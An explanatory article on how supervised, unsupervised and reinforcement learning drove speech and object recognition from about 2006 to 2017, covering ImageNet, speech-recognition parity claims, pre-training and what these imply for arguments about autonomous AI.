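# Supervised learning in speech and object recognition, and what it implies for autonomous AI

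## Labels, rewards and two meanings of autonomy

Supervised learning trains a computer program on labelled examples, which come with the right answer, such as photographs with the name of the object or recordings with a transcript. Between about 2010 and 2017 it made machines very good at recognising speech and objects. In *AI Dangers*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) pointed out that almost all of this progress had depended on labelled examples, while most data is unlabelled. They took this as one reason to think that machines able to improve and act by themselves were still far off. Their description of recognition was accurate then but no longer is, because much of the learning in both fields now uses unlabelled recordings and pictures. It is therefore unclear how strongly the facts about recognition still support their conclusion.

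The inference connects learning from labels with autonomy, and there are several kinds of each. A short video can show how the kinds of learning differ. In it, a dog chases a ball across a lawn and barks twice, and a woman off camera calls, "Leave it, Rex." A machine could learn from this clip in half a dozen ways, which differ mainly in what the program has to get right and who provided it.

### Learning from given answers

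In supervised learning, somebody looks at a frame of the video and types "dog". That word is the label, the correct answer attached to a training example. Somebody else listens to the soundtrack and types "Leave it, Rex", which is a label too. Write x for the input (the pixels, or the sound wave) and y for the label. The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters θ. Training means looking for values of θ that make the average loss over all n pairs as small as possible:

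R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

The loss L measures how wrong a single output is. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that the usual training procedure needs a loss that changes smoothly, so scoring right answers 0 and wrong ones 1 works poorly. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a dog?", a common substitute is cross-entropy. On a frame that contains a dog, it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to "dog". The loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.51 at 0.6 and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Gradient descent then computes which way changing each parameter would raise the average loss, moves the parameter slightly the other way, and repeats.

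A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a large enough model can memorise them. Researchers therefore measure the loss on a test set of pairs that were not used in training. This checks for generalisation, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as performance carrying over from seen examples to new ones from the same distribution. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) compares selecting a model by its performance on the training data to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Research fields can make the same mistake when many groups try many methods on one public dataset and publish the best scores. Seldin considers many of the popular datasets heavily overfitted for this reason.

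The guarantees hold only if the training examples, the test examples and whatever the model meets in use come from the same distribution, meaning that they are the same sort of thing in the same proportions. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. The difference can be obvious. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, mention a system for reading printed characters whose training data contains no Greek or Hebrew letters. But Duarte and colleagues show that a change in proportions is enough. Suppose half the training frames contain a dog, but only one frame in a hundred does on the street where the model is used. By Bayes' theorem, an output of 90 per cent then corresponds to a real probability of about 8 per cent, even though the dogs look the same as before.

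A program can also cause the shift. Seldin's example is software that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being true. This hardly matters for pure recognition, because naming a dog doesn't change it, but a machine that acts has the problem all the time.

### Learning from data that nobody labelled

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabeled data. A program might sort the frames of a thousand videos into clusters by similarity, or estimate how common different kinds of frame are. Rex may end up in a cluster with other dogs or in a cluster of lawns, because the program has no target that specifies grouping by dog rather than by grass. A person has to look at the clusters to name them.

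Self-supervised learning is a kind of unsupervised learning that makes its targets out of the data. For example, a model can be trained to predict a blanked-out part of a video frame, using what the camera recorded there as the target. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes this using a "task generator", a rule that turns each raw sample into an input and a target. Training then minimises an average loss, as in supervised learning, so the two methods are mathematically very similar. But a short piece of code now produces the y that a person used to type, for as many videos as anyone can store.

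With text, the method hides a word, such as "spiral" in "The Milky Way is a spiral galaxy", and the model has to recover it. Pictures are harder because a pixel, unlike a word, has no meaning on its own. Duarte and colleagues report that the masked autoencoder, an early method of this kind for images, had to hide about 75 per cent of the picture for training to succeed. Instead of filling in gaps, contrastive methods take two altered copies of one frame, such as a crop and a rotation, and train the model to give them similar internal descriptions, while giving copies of different frames different ones. The only training target is whether two copies came from the same frame.

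People are still part of the process. Dupoux and colleagues stress that both the dataset and the task generator usually take considerable expertise and careful tailoring to each domain. For example, someone had to decide that a rotated image of a dog still shows the same dog, and that decision relies on human knowledge about dogs even if it is written as a line of code.

Weak supervision uses noisy targets that already exist. The dog's owner may have put the video online with the caption "Rex vs the ball, round 9". She wrote it for her friends, and it doesn't contain the word "dog". But across millions of videos, captions match the pictures often enough for a model to learn from them. CLIP, a model from 2021, learns to turn images and texts into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that the vectors for a picture and its own text point in nearly the same direction. Duarte and colleagues classify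 CLIP as self-supervised learning, which is defensible, since the training task is to find matching pairs. "Weak supervision" seems more informative, because a person did describe the picture.

Developers often combine these methods with a smaller number of labels. In pre-training, the broad first stage, the model learns to fill in hidden patches in the clip and millions of others. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage aimed at a particular use, in which developers take, say, a few hundred frames with typed labels and continue adjusting some or all of the parameters. Pre-training can give the model an internal description that separates dogs from lawns, and fine-tuning then connects that description to the word "dog". Fine-tuning also helps against distribution shift, since developers can choose data closer to the intended use, though Dupoux and colleagues caution that it still takes a lot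 of human work and may fail.

### Learning from reward

So far the program has done nothing about the dog except describe it. Reinforcement learning means learning from trial and error which actions bring reward. A recording cannot respond to actions, so put a motorised camera in the garden and let a program turn it. At each step t the program receives a state sₜ (the current picture and the angle of the camera) and picks an action aₜ (left, right or stay). It then gets a reward r, which is 1 if the dog is in the frame and 0 if not. A system like this, which observes, chooses actions and sees their results over many steps, is an agent, and its rule for choosing is a policy, π. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

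J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is the average over all random outcomes, such as where Rex runs next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now.

An engineer writes the scoring rule, but nobody tells the program which way to turn, so it has to find that out itself. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The signal bar shows how good the reception is where you are standing, but not where to find a better spot. You also can't know that a spot is the best without having tried worse ones, so the program has to split its time between exploring and using what it has found. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds two further difficulties: the program's actions affect the data it gets later, and feedback may arrive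 long after the decision that led to it.

Any supervised problem can be turned into a reinforcement problem by treating a small loss as a large reward, but Barto and Dietterich find no general way to do the reverse. In practice, the two kinds of learning mix easily. For example, the garden camera needs a way to detect whether the dog is in the frame, and this would probably be a recogniser trained on typed labels. A system can also generate its own rewards, such as a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly, which researchers call curiosity.

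A shortcut is to train a model on an afternoon of a person steering the camera with a joystick. Each picture is stored with the movement the person made, and the model learns to predict the movement from the picture. This is imitation learning, which is supervised learning of actions with a demonstrator's choices as the labels. The camera can then follow a dog around a garden unattended, having learned only from labelled pictures.

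### Acting alone and learning alone

The joystick case is awkward for the argument from labels, which holds that autonomous machines are remote because recognition relies on labelled data. Whether the argument works depends largely on what "autonomous" means. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* applies the word to an agent that acts in the world without human intervention, and calls an agent semi-autonomous if a person stays in the loop. In this sense, autonomous action means carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Other writers call a system less autonomous the more it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own experience. That is closer to autonomous learning, which means acquiring new knowledge or skill without people choosing the data, the targets and the training schedule.

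A machine can act without human control and still be unable to learn on its own. Suppose a program can drive a car across a city for an hour without human help, but its developers froze its parameters before the car left the factory. If it handles a junction unlike any in its training data clumsily, it will keep doing so until engineers collect new footage, retrain the model and send out an update. Dupoux and colleagues think this is generally true of current AI. They say that models learn "essentially nothing" once in use, and that the learning is "outsourced" to human experts. Continual learning would change this by letting a system keep learning during use without losing what it learned before.

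In the reverse case, a program gets a thousand hours of speech in some language, with no transcripts. It cuts the sound into short slices and groups similar ones, and the groups may roughly resemble the language's consonants and vowels. Researchers call this acoustic unit discovery. No one told the program what the sounds were, and it does nothing with the groups except store them in a file.

The program learned without labels, but people still picked those recordings, wrote the rule for grouping them and decided when to stop. "Independent" can refer to the data, the objective, the choice of actions or the timing of learning, and a system may be independent in one of these respects and wholly dependent in the others.

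| System | Who picks the data? | Who sets the objective? | Who chooses actions in use? | When does it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog recogniser with typed labels | People | People | No actions | Before use |
| Sound-grouping program | People | People | No actions | Before use |
| Frozen driving program | People | People | The program | Before use |
| Garden camera with a reward, then frozen | Partly the program, by where it points | People | The program | Before use |
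| Advertisement picker | Partly the program, by what it shows | People | The program | During use |

The advertisement picker is one of Seldin's examples of online learning, in which acting, observing and analysing form a permanent loop. The other rows of the table are batch learning, where the result is fixed before it is put to use. The program shows a visitor one advertisement, records whether the visitor clicks, and adjusts. It gets no data on what would have happened with a different advertisement. By the table it is more independent than the car, but independence is separate from power, and hardly anyone would worry about a program that can only choose from a list of advertisements.

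People set the objective in every row of the table. That would still be true of a system driven by curiosity, because somebody has to write the formula for what counts as novel. Even the autonomous learning machine that Dupoux and colleagues propose has a fixed rule at its core for when to explore, plan or act. They compare this rule to what an animal inherits through evolution.

The first two rows are identical, although one program learned from labels and the other had none. Removing labels saves a lot of typing and lets a model learn from far more data, but it doesn't by itself transfer any of these four decisions from people to the machine. The driving program would still drive if it had learned everything it does from labels.

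## 2009 to 2016: Labelled data makes speech and object recognition work

Supervised training of neural networks was an old method by 2009. Researchers had used small networks on speech around 1990, but the computers and training methods of the time couldn't handle large networks or large datasets. Object recognition also had little labelled data. Caltech 101, a standard collection, had about 9,000 images, and PASCAL VOC, the main competition dataset, had about 30,000.

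### Building ImageNet

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) at Princeton set out to collect tens of millions of labelled pictures. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets and arranges the sets from general to specific. For example, "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog" and eventually under "mammal". For each category, a program sent several image search engines the synonyms, longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

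People had to check which candidate pictures matched their categories. The researchers first planned to use students. In *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) calculated that checking 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories three times, at two pictures a second, would take one person about 19 years without stopping. The researchers instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the pictures.

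Each worker saw a batch of candidate pictures with the definition of one category, and marked the pictures that contained it. Workers make mistakes and disagree about fine distinctions, so several people judged each picture, and the number depended on the category. For each category, at least ten people voted on each picture in a first sample, and a program used their votes to estimate the probability that a picture with a given tally showed the category. Two yes votes and no noes meant a 97 per cent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 per cent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. For the remaining pictures, voting continued until the probability passed a fixed threshold.

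ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories in 2009. By August 2014 it had 14.2 million in 21,841, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research used a much smaller part of it, the dataset for a yearly competition that began in 2010. The competition dataset had 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds from 2012 on. It had about 1.2 million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and at least 100,000 for the final test.

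Deng and colleagues had other people recheck a sample of the labels and found 99.7 per cent of them correct. But Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the competition's validation pictures in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and judged about 12 per cent of the labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the pictures needed more than one label and that 3.8 per cent showed nothing from the 1,000 categories.

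Much of this gap probably comes from the question the workers answered. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that workers confirmed or rejected one proposed label without knowing the alternatives. Someone who sees a small wiry dog and the words "Norfolk terrier" may reasonably click yes, unaware that the list has two dozen terrier breeds. Rechecking the label with the same question will miss this mistake.

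### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is a smaller grid of weights, say three by three. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. If each row of the filter is −1, 0, 1, the sum is zero on a plain patch and large where a dark area on the left meets a bright one on the right, so the output is a map of vertical edges. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to design such a filter. Because the network uses the same weights across the whole picture, the filter responds to an edge wherever it is.

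Each layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. In between, many networks use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The maps shrink and exact position matters less. Later filters therefore cover more of the picture and can respond to combinations of edges, such as an ear. The last layers combine everything into one score xⱼ for each category j, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

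pⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

With only three categories, a network might give a frame of Rex, a German shepherd, a score of 2 for "German shepherd", 1 for "husky" and 0 for "microwave". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the labelled category, so it is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. With all 1,000 categories, an untrained network that rated them equally likely would have a loss of ln 1000, about 6.9.

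The slope of the loss with respect to each score is pⱼ − dⱼ, where dⱼ is 1 for the category the crowd chose as the label and 0 for the others. The crowd's work affects the calculation only by determining which dⱼ is 1. Here the slopes are −0.33 for "German shepherd", 0.24 for "husky" and 0.09 for "microwave". Gradient descent therefore raises the score for "German shepherd" and lowers the other two, "husky" more than "microwave" because the network gave it a higher probability. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus applied layer by layer, converts these three numbers into a small change for every weight in the network.

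### The 2012 competition and the 5 per cent human

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters. They used graphics processors, which made that much arithmetic practical. To limit memorising, they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

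The competition measured top-5 error, the share of pictures whose label was not among the five categories a program named. Krizhevsky and colleagues won in 2012 with an error of 16.4 per cent, and the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 per cent.

| Year | Winning team | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | Hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
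| 2012 | Toronto (SuperVision) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |

The error went on falling after that, to about 3 per cent in 2016 by Fei-Fei and Deng's count.

The Tokyo team had the same labels as the Toronto team, so the labels alone can't explain Toronto's lead. The Tokyo team summarised each picture with formulas that researchers had designed, and trained a fairly simple classifier on the result. The Toronto team also entered a version trained on additional ImageNet pictures, which had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The extra labelled data lowered Toronto's error rate by about one percentage point, while its lead over Tokyo without that data was almost ten. The competition's training set didn't change between 2012 and 2014, so the drop in the winning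 error rate from 16.4 to 6.7 per cent came from better networks and more computing. Still, a million labels were probably necessary to train a network with 60 million parameters from scratch in 2012.

People often compared these numbers with a human error rate of about 5 per cent, which came from a single person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. His error rate was 5.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0 per cent.

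Of the first annotator's roughly 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar breeds or species, and 18 from not realising that the right category was on the list. Without those 46 errors, the annotator's error rate would have been about 2 per cent. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, and the annotator made no errors of that kind. Photo filters accounted for another 13 per cent of GoogLeNet's errors.

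So the 5 per cent figure measures how well one trained person could use an unfamiliar list of categories, many of them dog breeds. It doesn't measure how well people see, how few examples they need to learn a new object, or whether they understand what is going on in a picture. Once programs got below it, even the ranking became hard to interpret, because given the label errors Volkov and colleagues found, part of a program's advantage over a person could come from having learned the habits of ImageNet's annotators.

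### Lining up sounds with words

Speech poses a problem that photographs don't, because a transcript has no time stamps. A recogniser first cuts the sound into short overlapping frames. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) used 25-millisecond frames, starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduced each to 40 numbers that describe the energy in different frequency bands. A 1.2-second recording of "Leave it, Rex" would give about 120 frames, but its label is just the three words, without any record of which frames contain the "v".

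*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how the older systems worked. A pronunciation dictionary broke each word into phones, its individual sounds. A hidden Markov model then treated each phone as a short series of states, typically three, for its beginning, middle and end. A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours, so a full system had thousands of states. A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each frame of audio fitted each state, representing the state's typical sounds as a set of overlapping bell curves over the possible frames.

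Given a transcript, the program can look up which states must occur and in what order, so only the timing is unknown. It then searches for the timing that best fits the frames, a step called forced alignment. It might assign frames 1 to 4 to the first state of "l", frames 5 to 9 to the second, and so on to the end of "Rex".

Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep networks. The network takes several neighbouring frames and produces a probability for every state, using the same softmax and cross-entropy as in object recognition. In the method they describe, an older Gaussian system produced the target for each frame by forced alignment, turning three words typed by a person into about 120 labels.

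The networks outperformed carefully tuned Gaussian systems on a range of tests, sometimes by a large margin. Hinton and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. A speaker controls only a few things, such as the position of the tongue and lips, so the sounds of speech probably lie near a curved surface within the space of all possible frames. Covering such a surface takes a great many Gaussians, even when the surface is as simple to describe as a sphere. A deep network can fit it more efficiently. These early networks also had unsupervised pre-training before they were trained on labelled data.

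### Learning from transcripts alone

This arrangement still relied on a dictionary, a list of phones and an older recogniser to do the aligning. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a network, trained at the Chinese company Baidu, that goes from sound to letters without any of them. At each time step, the network gives a probability to every letter, the space, the apostrophe and an extra "blank" symbol. To read the output, a program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If the blank is written as a dash, "it" can be spelled in five ways over three time steps: iit, itt, –it, i–t and it–.

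The loss function, connectionist temporal classification or CTC, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the transcript, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The sequence iit then has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.112. The other four have probabilities 0.280, 0.014, 0.168 and 0.080. The total is 0.654, and the loss is −ln 0.654, about 0.42. Training increases the total, and the loss does not depend on which of the five sequences supplies the increase. For real recordings the list of sequences would be too long to write out, but a program can compute the sum one step at a time without listing them.

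Amodei and colleagues trained their system on 11,940 hours of transcribed English and 9,400 hours of transcribed Mandarin. Listening to the English recordings alone would take about four years at eight hours a day. The same basic design served both languages, with Chinese characters in place of letters, and on several benchmarks its transcripts matched or beat those of Mechanical Turk workers. The system still used a separate language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is, to help choose between possible transcripts. But Baidu's approach reduced the need for experts in phonetics and, if anything, increased the need for labelled data.

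### Parity on the telephone

Xiong and colleagues, at Microsoft, worked on a harder kind of speech, recorded telephone conversations. The measure is word error rate: the number of wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Dropping "it" from "Leave it, Rex" is an error rate of 33 per cent. In the version of their paper revised in February 2017, they reported these rates on a standard test from 2000:

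| Test recordings | Microsoft's system | Professional transcribers |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (strangers discussing a set topic) | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| CallHome (friends and family) | 11.0% | 11.3% |

Researchers had long cited 4 per cent as the human error rate, but Xiong and colleagues traced that number to a "personal communication" whose origin nobody could establish. To measure the rate themselves, they added the test recordings to the weekly batch that a commercial firm already transcribed for Microsoft. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it, and neither knew that it was a test. This is a fair measure of ordinary professional work, but it may understate how well people can do without deadlines. In earlier research on similar recordings, extremely careful transcribers disagreed with one another on only 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of words, compared with 9.6 per cent for quick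 transcripts.

IBM's speech researchers objected on these grounds. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) set a new machine record on Switchboard but denied that anyone had reached parity, because expert transcribers asked by IBM for high-quality work made fewer errors than Microsoft had reported for human transcribers. IBM seems right to reject the word "parity", but its objection doesn't undermine the more modest claim that a machine had become about as accurate as a paid transcription service on this test.

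Most of Microsoft's training transcripts were of the quick kind, so the finished system made fewer errors than its own labels probably contained. This is possible because careless slips are random and largely cancel out over thousands of hours, though consistent faults do not. The system's most common mistake was to confuse "uh", which signals that the speaker wants to go on, with "uh-huh", which invites the other person to go on. People rarely mixed these up. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the quick transcripts had treated the two inconsistently.

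### What more labels bought

Microsoft's results also indicate how much accuracy depended on the quantity of transcribed speech. With 300 hours of training audio, one of its networks had an error rate of 10.0 per cent on Switchboard and 19.2 per cent on CallHome. With the full 2,000 hours, the same type of network had error rates of 8.6 and 14.8 per cent. Nearly seven times as much labelled speech removed about a seventh of the errors on the easier test and almost a quarter on the harder one.

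For pictures, the best evidence from the period comes from Google. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) observed that networks had become much larger and processors much more powerful since 2012, but researchers were still training on the same million ImageNet pictures. They instead trained networks on an internal Google collection of 300 million pictures and on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million. Then they fine-tuned each network for other tasks, such as object detection, in which a program must draw a box around every object and name it.

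Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, N:

performance ≈ a + b log₁₀ N

Under this rule, going from 10 to 100 million pictures gains b points, and so does going from 30 to 300 million. The next gain of that size would take 3 billion. Training on 300 million pictures rather than ImageNet's million raised the score on a standard detection test from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. On ImageNet itself, the network's first guess was right 79.2 per cent of the time, up from 77.5. These gains are small for more than 200 times the data. They may understate what the data could do, because larger networks benefited more and the training run, which took two months on 50 graphics processors, was only partial. An earlier study that used 100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr had found that performance levelled off, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to its smaller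 networks.

An algorithm assigned 375 million labels to those 300 million pictures, using text and other signals from the web, links between pages and user behaviour, and no crowd of workers checked the results. About 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses, for example, were labelled "tortoise". Precise categories also mattered little. When Sun and colleagues took 30 million pictures and cut the list from about 18,000 categories to roughly the 1,000 in ImageNet, the detection score fell only from 31.9 to 31.2.

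This is closer to weak supervision than to ImageNet's voting. It suggests that, by the year Dubhashi and Lappin published their argument, large-scale training in object recognition could already be done without people labelling pictures one by one. The speech model Whisper was later trained in a similar way, on transcripts found on the web. Sun and colleagues still relied on human labels in the smaller datasets they used for fine-tuning and in every test of whether the network had improved.

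## 2006 to 2017: Why learning without labels fell behind

Learning without labels started the revival of deep networks. In 2006 researchers found that they could train a network with several layers if each layer first learned from the inputs alone, and for a few years the best deep networks usually began this way. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition skipped that step, and so did most of its successors, partly because supervised training had become easier and partly because a label specifies which differences between pictures matter. The tasks then used in place of labels, such as rebuilding a picture or predicting the next video frame, mostly rewarded networks for getting irrelevant detail right.

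### Training one layer at a time

Before 2006, backpropagation from random starting weights usually gave poor results in networks with many layers. Glorot and Bengio (2010) wrote in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that nobody appeared to have trained such networks successfully before 2006. Convolutional networks that read digits were arguably an exception. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) avoided the problem by training one layer at a time.

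Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which connects a layer of pixels to a layer of features that are either on or off. Given a handwritten digit, each feature switches on with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the pixels. The program then runs the same weights in the other direction, from features to pixels, to produce a reconstruction of the digit. A 2007 review by Hinton, *Learning multiple layers of representation*, gives the rule for changing the weight between pixel i and feature j:

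Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon)

Each term in angle brackets is how often the pixel and the feature are on together, first for real digits and then for reconstructions, and ε is a small step size. If the two are on together for 30 per cent of real digits but only 20 per cent of reconstructions, the weight rises by 0.1ε. The rule does not use the digit's label. When the first layer is finished, the program freezes that layer's weights, uses its features as the input for a second machine, and repeats the process for each further layer.

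The network used labels only at the top layer, as an extra part of its input. After layer-by-layer training it misread 2.49 per cent of 10,000 test digits. Further training of all the layers together cut this to 1.25 per cent, and the whole process took about a week. The best rival method, a support vector machine, misread 1.4 per cent, and the best comparable network trained by backpropagation misread 1.51 per cent. These figures are for a version of the test in which programs could not use any knowledge of how the pixels were arranged, and even in 2006 the unsupervised method was ahead only under that restriction. Without it, a supervised convolutional network trained on stretched copies of the digits had already reached an error rate of 0.4 per cent.

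Unsupervised pre-training was still a large advance, because it worked for deep networks in general. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) reported in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* that the best results on supervised tasks involved an unsupervised stage, usually pre-training. According to *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), the method also won a 2011 competition in transfer learning, the reuse of what a program learned on one task for another.

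### Why pre-training became unnecessary

Learning without labels fell behind partly because networks began using a different formula for each unit's output. Many older networks passed each unit's total input through an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so after eight layers the correction has shrunk by a factor of at least 4⁸, or 65,536, before counting the weights, and the lowest layers hardly learn. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for any positive input. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that networks of these units could reach their best performance without any pre-training if the labelled dataset was large, though they could still benefit from extra unlabelled data.

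Pre-training had also helped to keep networks from memorising their training examples, but simpler methods could do that too. These included dropout and data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the labelled pictures. Meanwhile, graphics processors made long supervised training runs practical.

Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, measured how much pre-training still improved accuracy. They pre-trained a network without labels on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, then fine-tuned it with varying numbers of labels. With 1,000 labelled pictures, pre-training added 4.09 percentage points to an accuracy of 44.3 per cent, more than augmentation (2.67) or dropout (0.59) did alone. All three together added 15.86 points. With all 50,000 pictures labelled, pre-training lowered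 accuracy by 0.67 points.

In the same experiment, increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 50,000 raised accuracy from 44.3 to 80.2 per cent without any of the three aids. Pre-training on the same pictures was a poor replacement for the extra 49,000 labels, and it did not help once researchers had them.

### Ten million video frames

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Stanford and Google, 2011) reported the best-known unsupervised result of the period. The team trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network was an autoencoder, which computes features from a picture and then rebuilds the picture from them. The loss was the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, plus a term that encouraged similar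 features to form groups.

One unit in the trained network responded strongly to cat faces. The network had no output called "cat", so Le and colleagues needed labelled pictures to find this unit. They tested the units on 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, trying 20 thresholds for each unit, and reported the best result, which was 74.8 per cent accuracy. Always answering "no cat" would have been right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the best unit in the same network before training reached 66.0 per cent. Another unit scored 81.7 per cent on human faces, still far too low for a usable detector. When they retrained the network without pictures containing detectable faces, that figure fell to 72.5 per cent, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them.

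Le and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on labelled ImageNet pictures, after pre-training that included ImageNet pictures as well as video frames:

| Method | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Le and colleagues, labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Le and colleagues, with pre-training | 19.2% | 15.8% |

These figures are accuracies, and random guessing on the larger set would score below 0.005 per cent. The network beat the previous best on that set by 6.5 points, of which 4.3 came from training a very large network on labels and 2.2 from pre-training. Although the result became famous for learning without labels, it was mostly early evidence that training on labels works well with enough computing.

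### What a label adds

If pictures of a dog on grass and on snow are both labeled "dog", a program can learn from them to ignore the ground. Without labels, it may just as easily group pictures by lawn as by dog. Bengio and colleagues considered the lack of a clear training target one of the main challenges of the field. A classifier should make as few mistakes as possible, but it is unclear what a network should learn from pictures when nobody has decided what they are for.

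Autoencoders are trained to reproduce everything in the input, but a squared error gives most weight to whatever fills most of the picture. In a photograph of 40,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the lawn might cover 30,000 pixels and Rex's ears 200. Getting the lawn's brightness wrong by 0.1 adds 30,000 × 0.1² = 300 to the loss. Smoothing away the ears, with an error of 0.5 per pixel, adds only 200 × 0.5² = 50, so a network that can encode only one of the two will learn the lawn.

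Balestriero and LeCun (2024) later tested this idea in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a set of pictures varies and ranks them by how much of the variation in pixel values they explain. The top patterns are broad areas of light and colour, and the lower ones are finer detail. A classifier trained on pictures reduced to the top patterns, which explained 90 per cent of the variation, reached 45 per cent accuracy on a 200-category test. Another, trained on the bottom patterns, which explained only 20 per cent of the variation, reached 55 per cent accuracy. The two sets of patterns overlap slightly. Autoencoders learn the top patterns first and learn the more useful lower ones only if training lasts long enough.

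How much reconstruction and classification conflict depends on the pictures. Balestriero and LeCun found that the two need largely the same features when pictures have no background. This may explain why unsupervised learning did so well on handwritten digits in 2006 and then gave disappointing results on photographs. The conflict also depends on the training task. Training a model to reconstruct a whole picture from one with parts hidden can help classification, while adding random noise to every pixel does not. Some of the later successes came from choosing such tasks better.

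### Predicting two futures at once

Video seems to offer a better target, because predicting what happens next should require some knowledge of objects and how they move. The trouble is that several things could happen next. Suppose Rex is about to run either left or right around a tree, with equal probability, and a certain pixel will be black (0) if he goes left and white (1) if he goes right. If the network predicts the value p, its expected squared error is

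½p² + ½(1 − p)²

The expected squared error is 0.5 if the network predicts black or white, and 0.25 if it predicts grey (p = 0.5). Grey is therefore the best prediction, even though it is certain to be wrong. Over the whole frame, the network minimizes its error by drawing a faint dog on each side of the tree.

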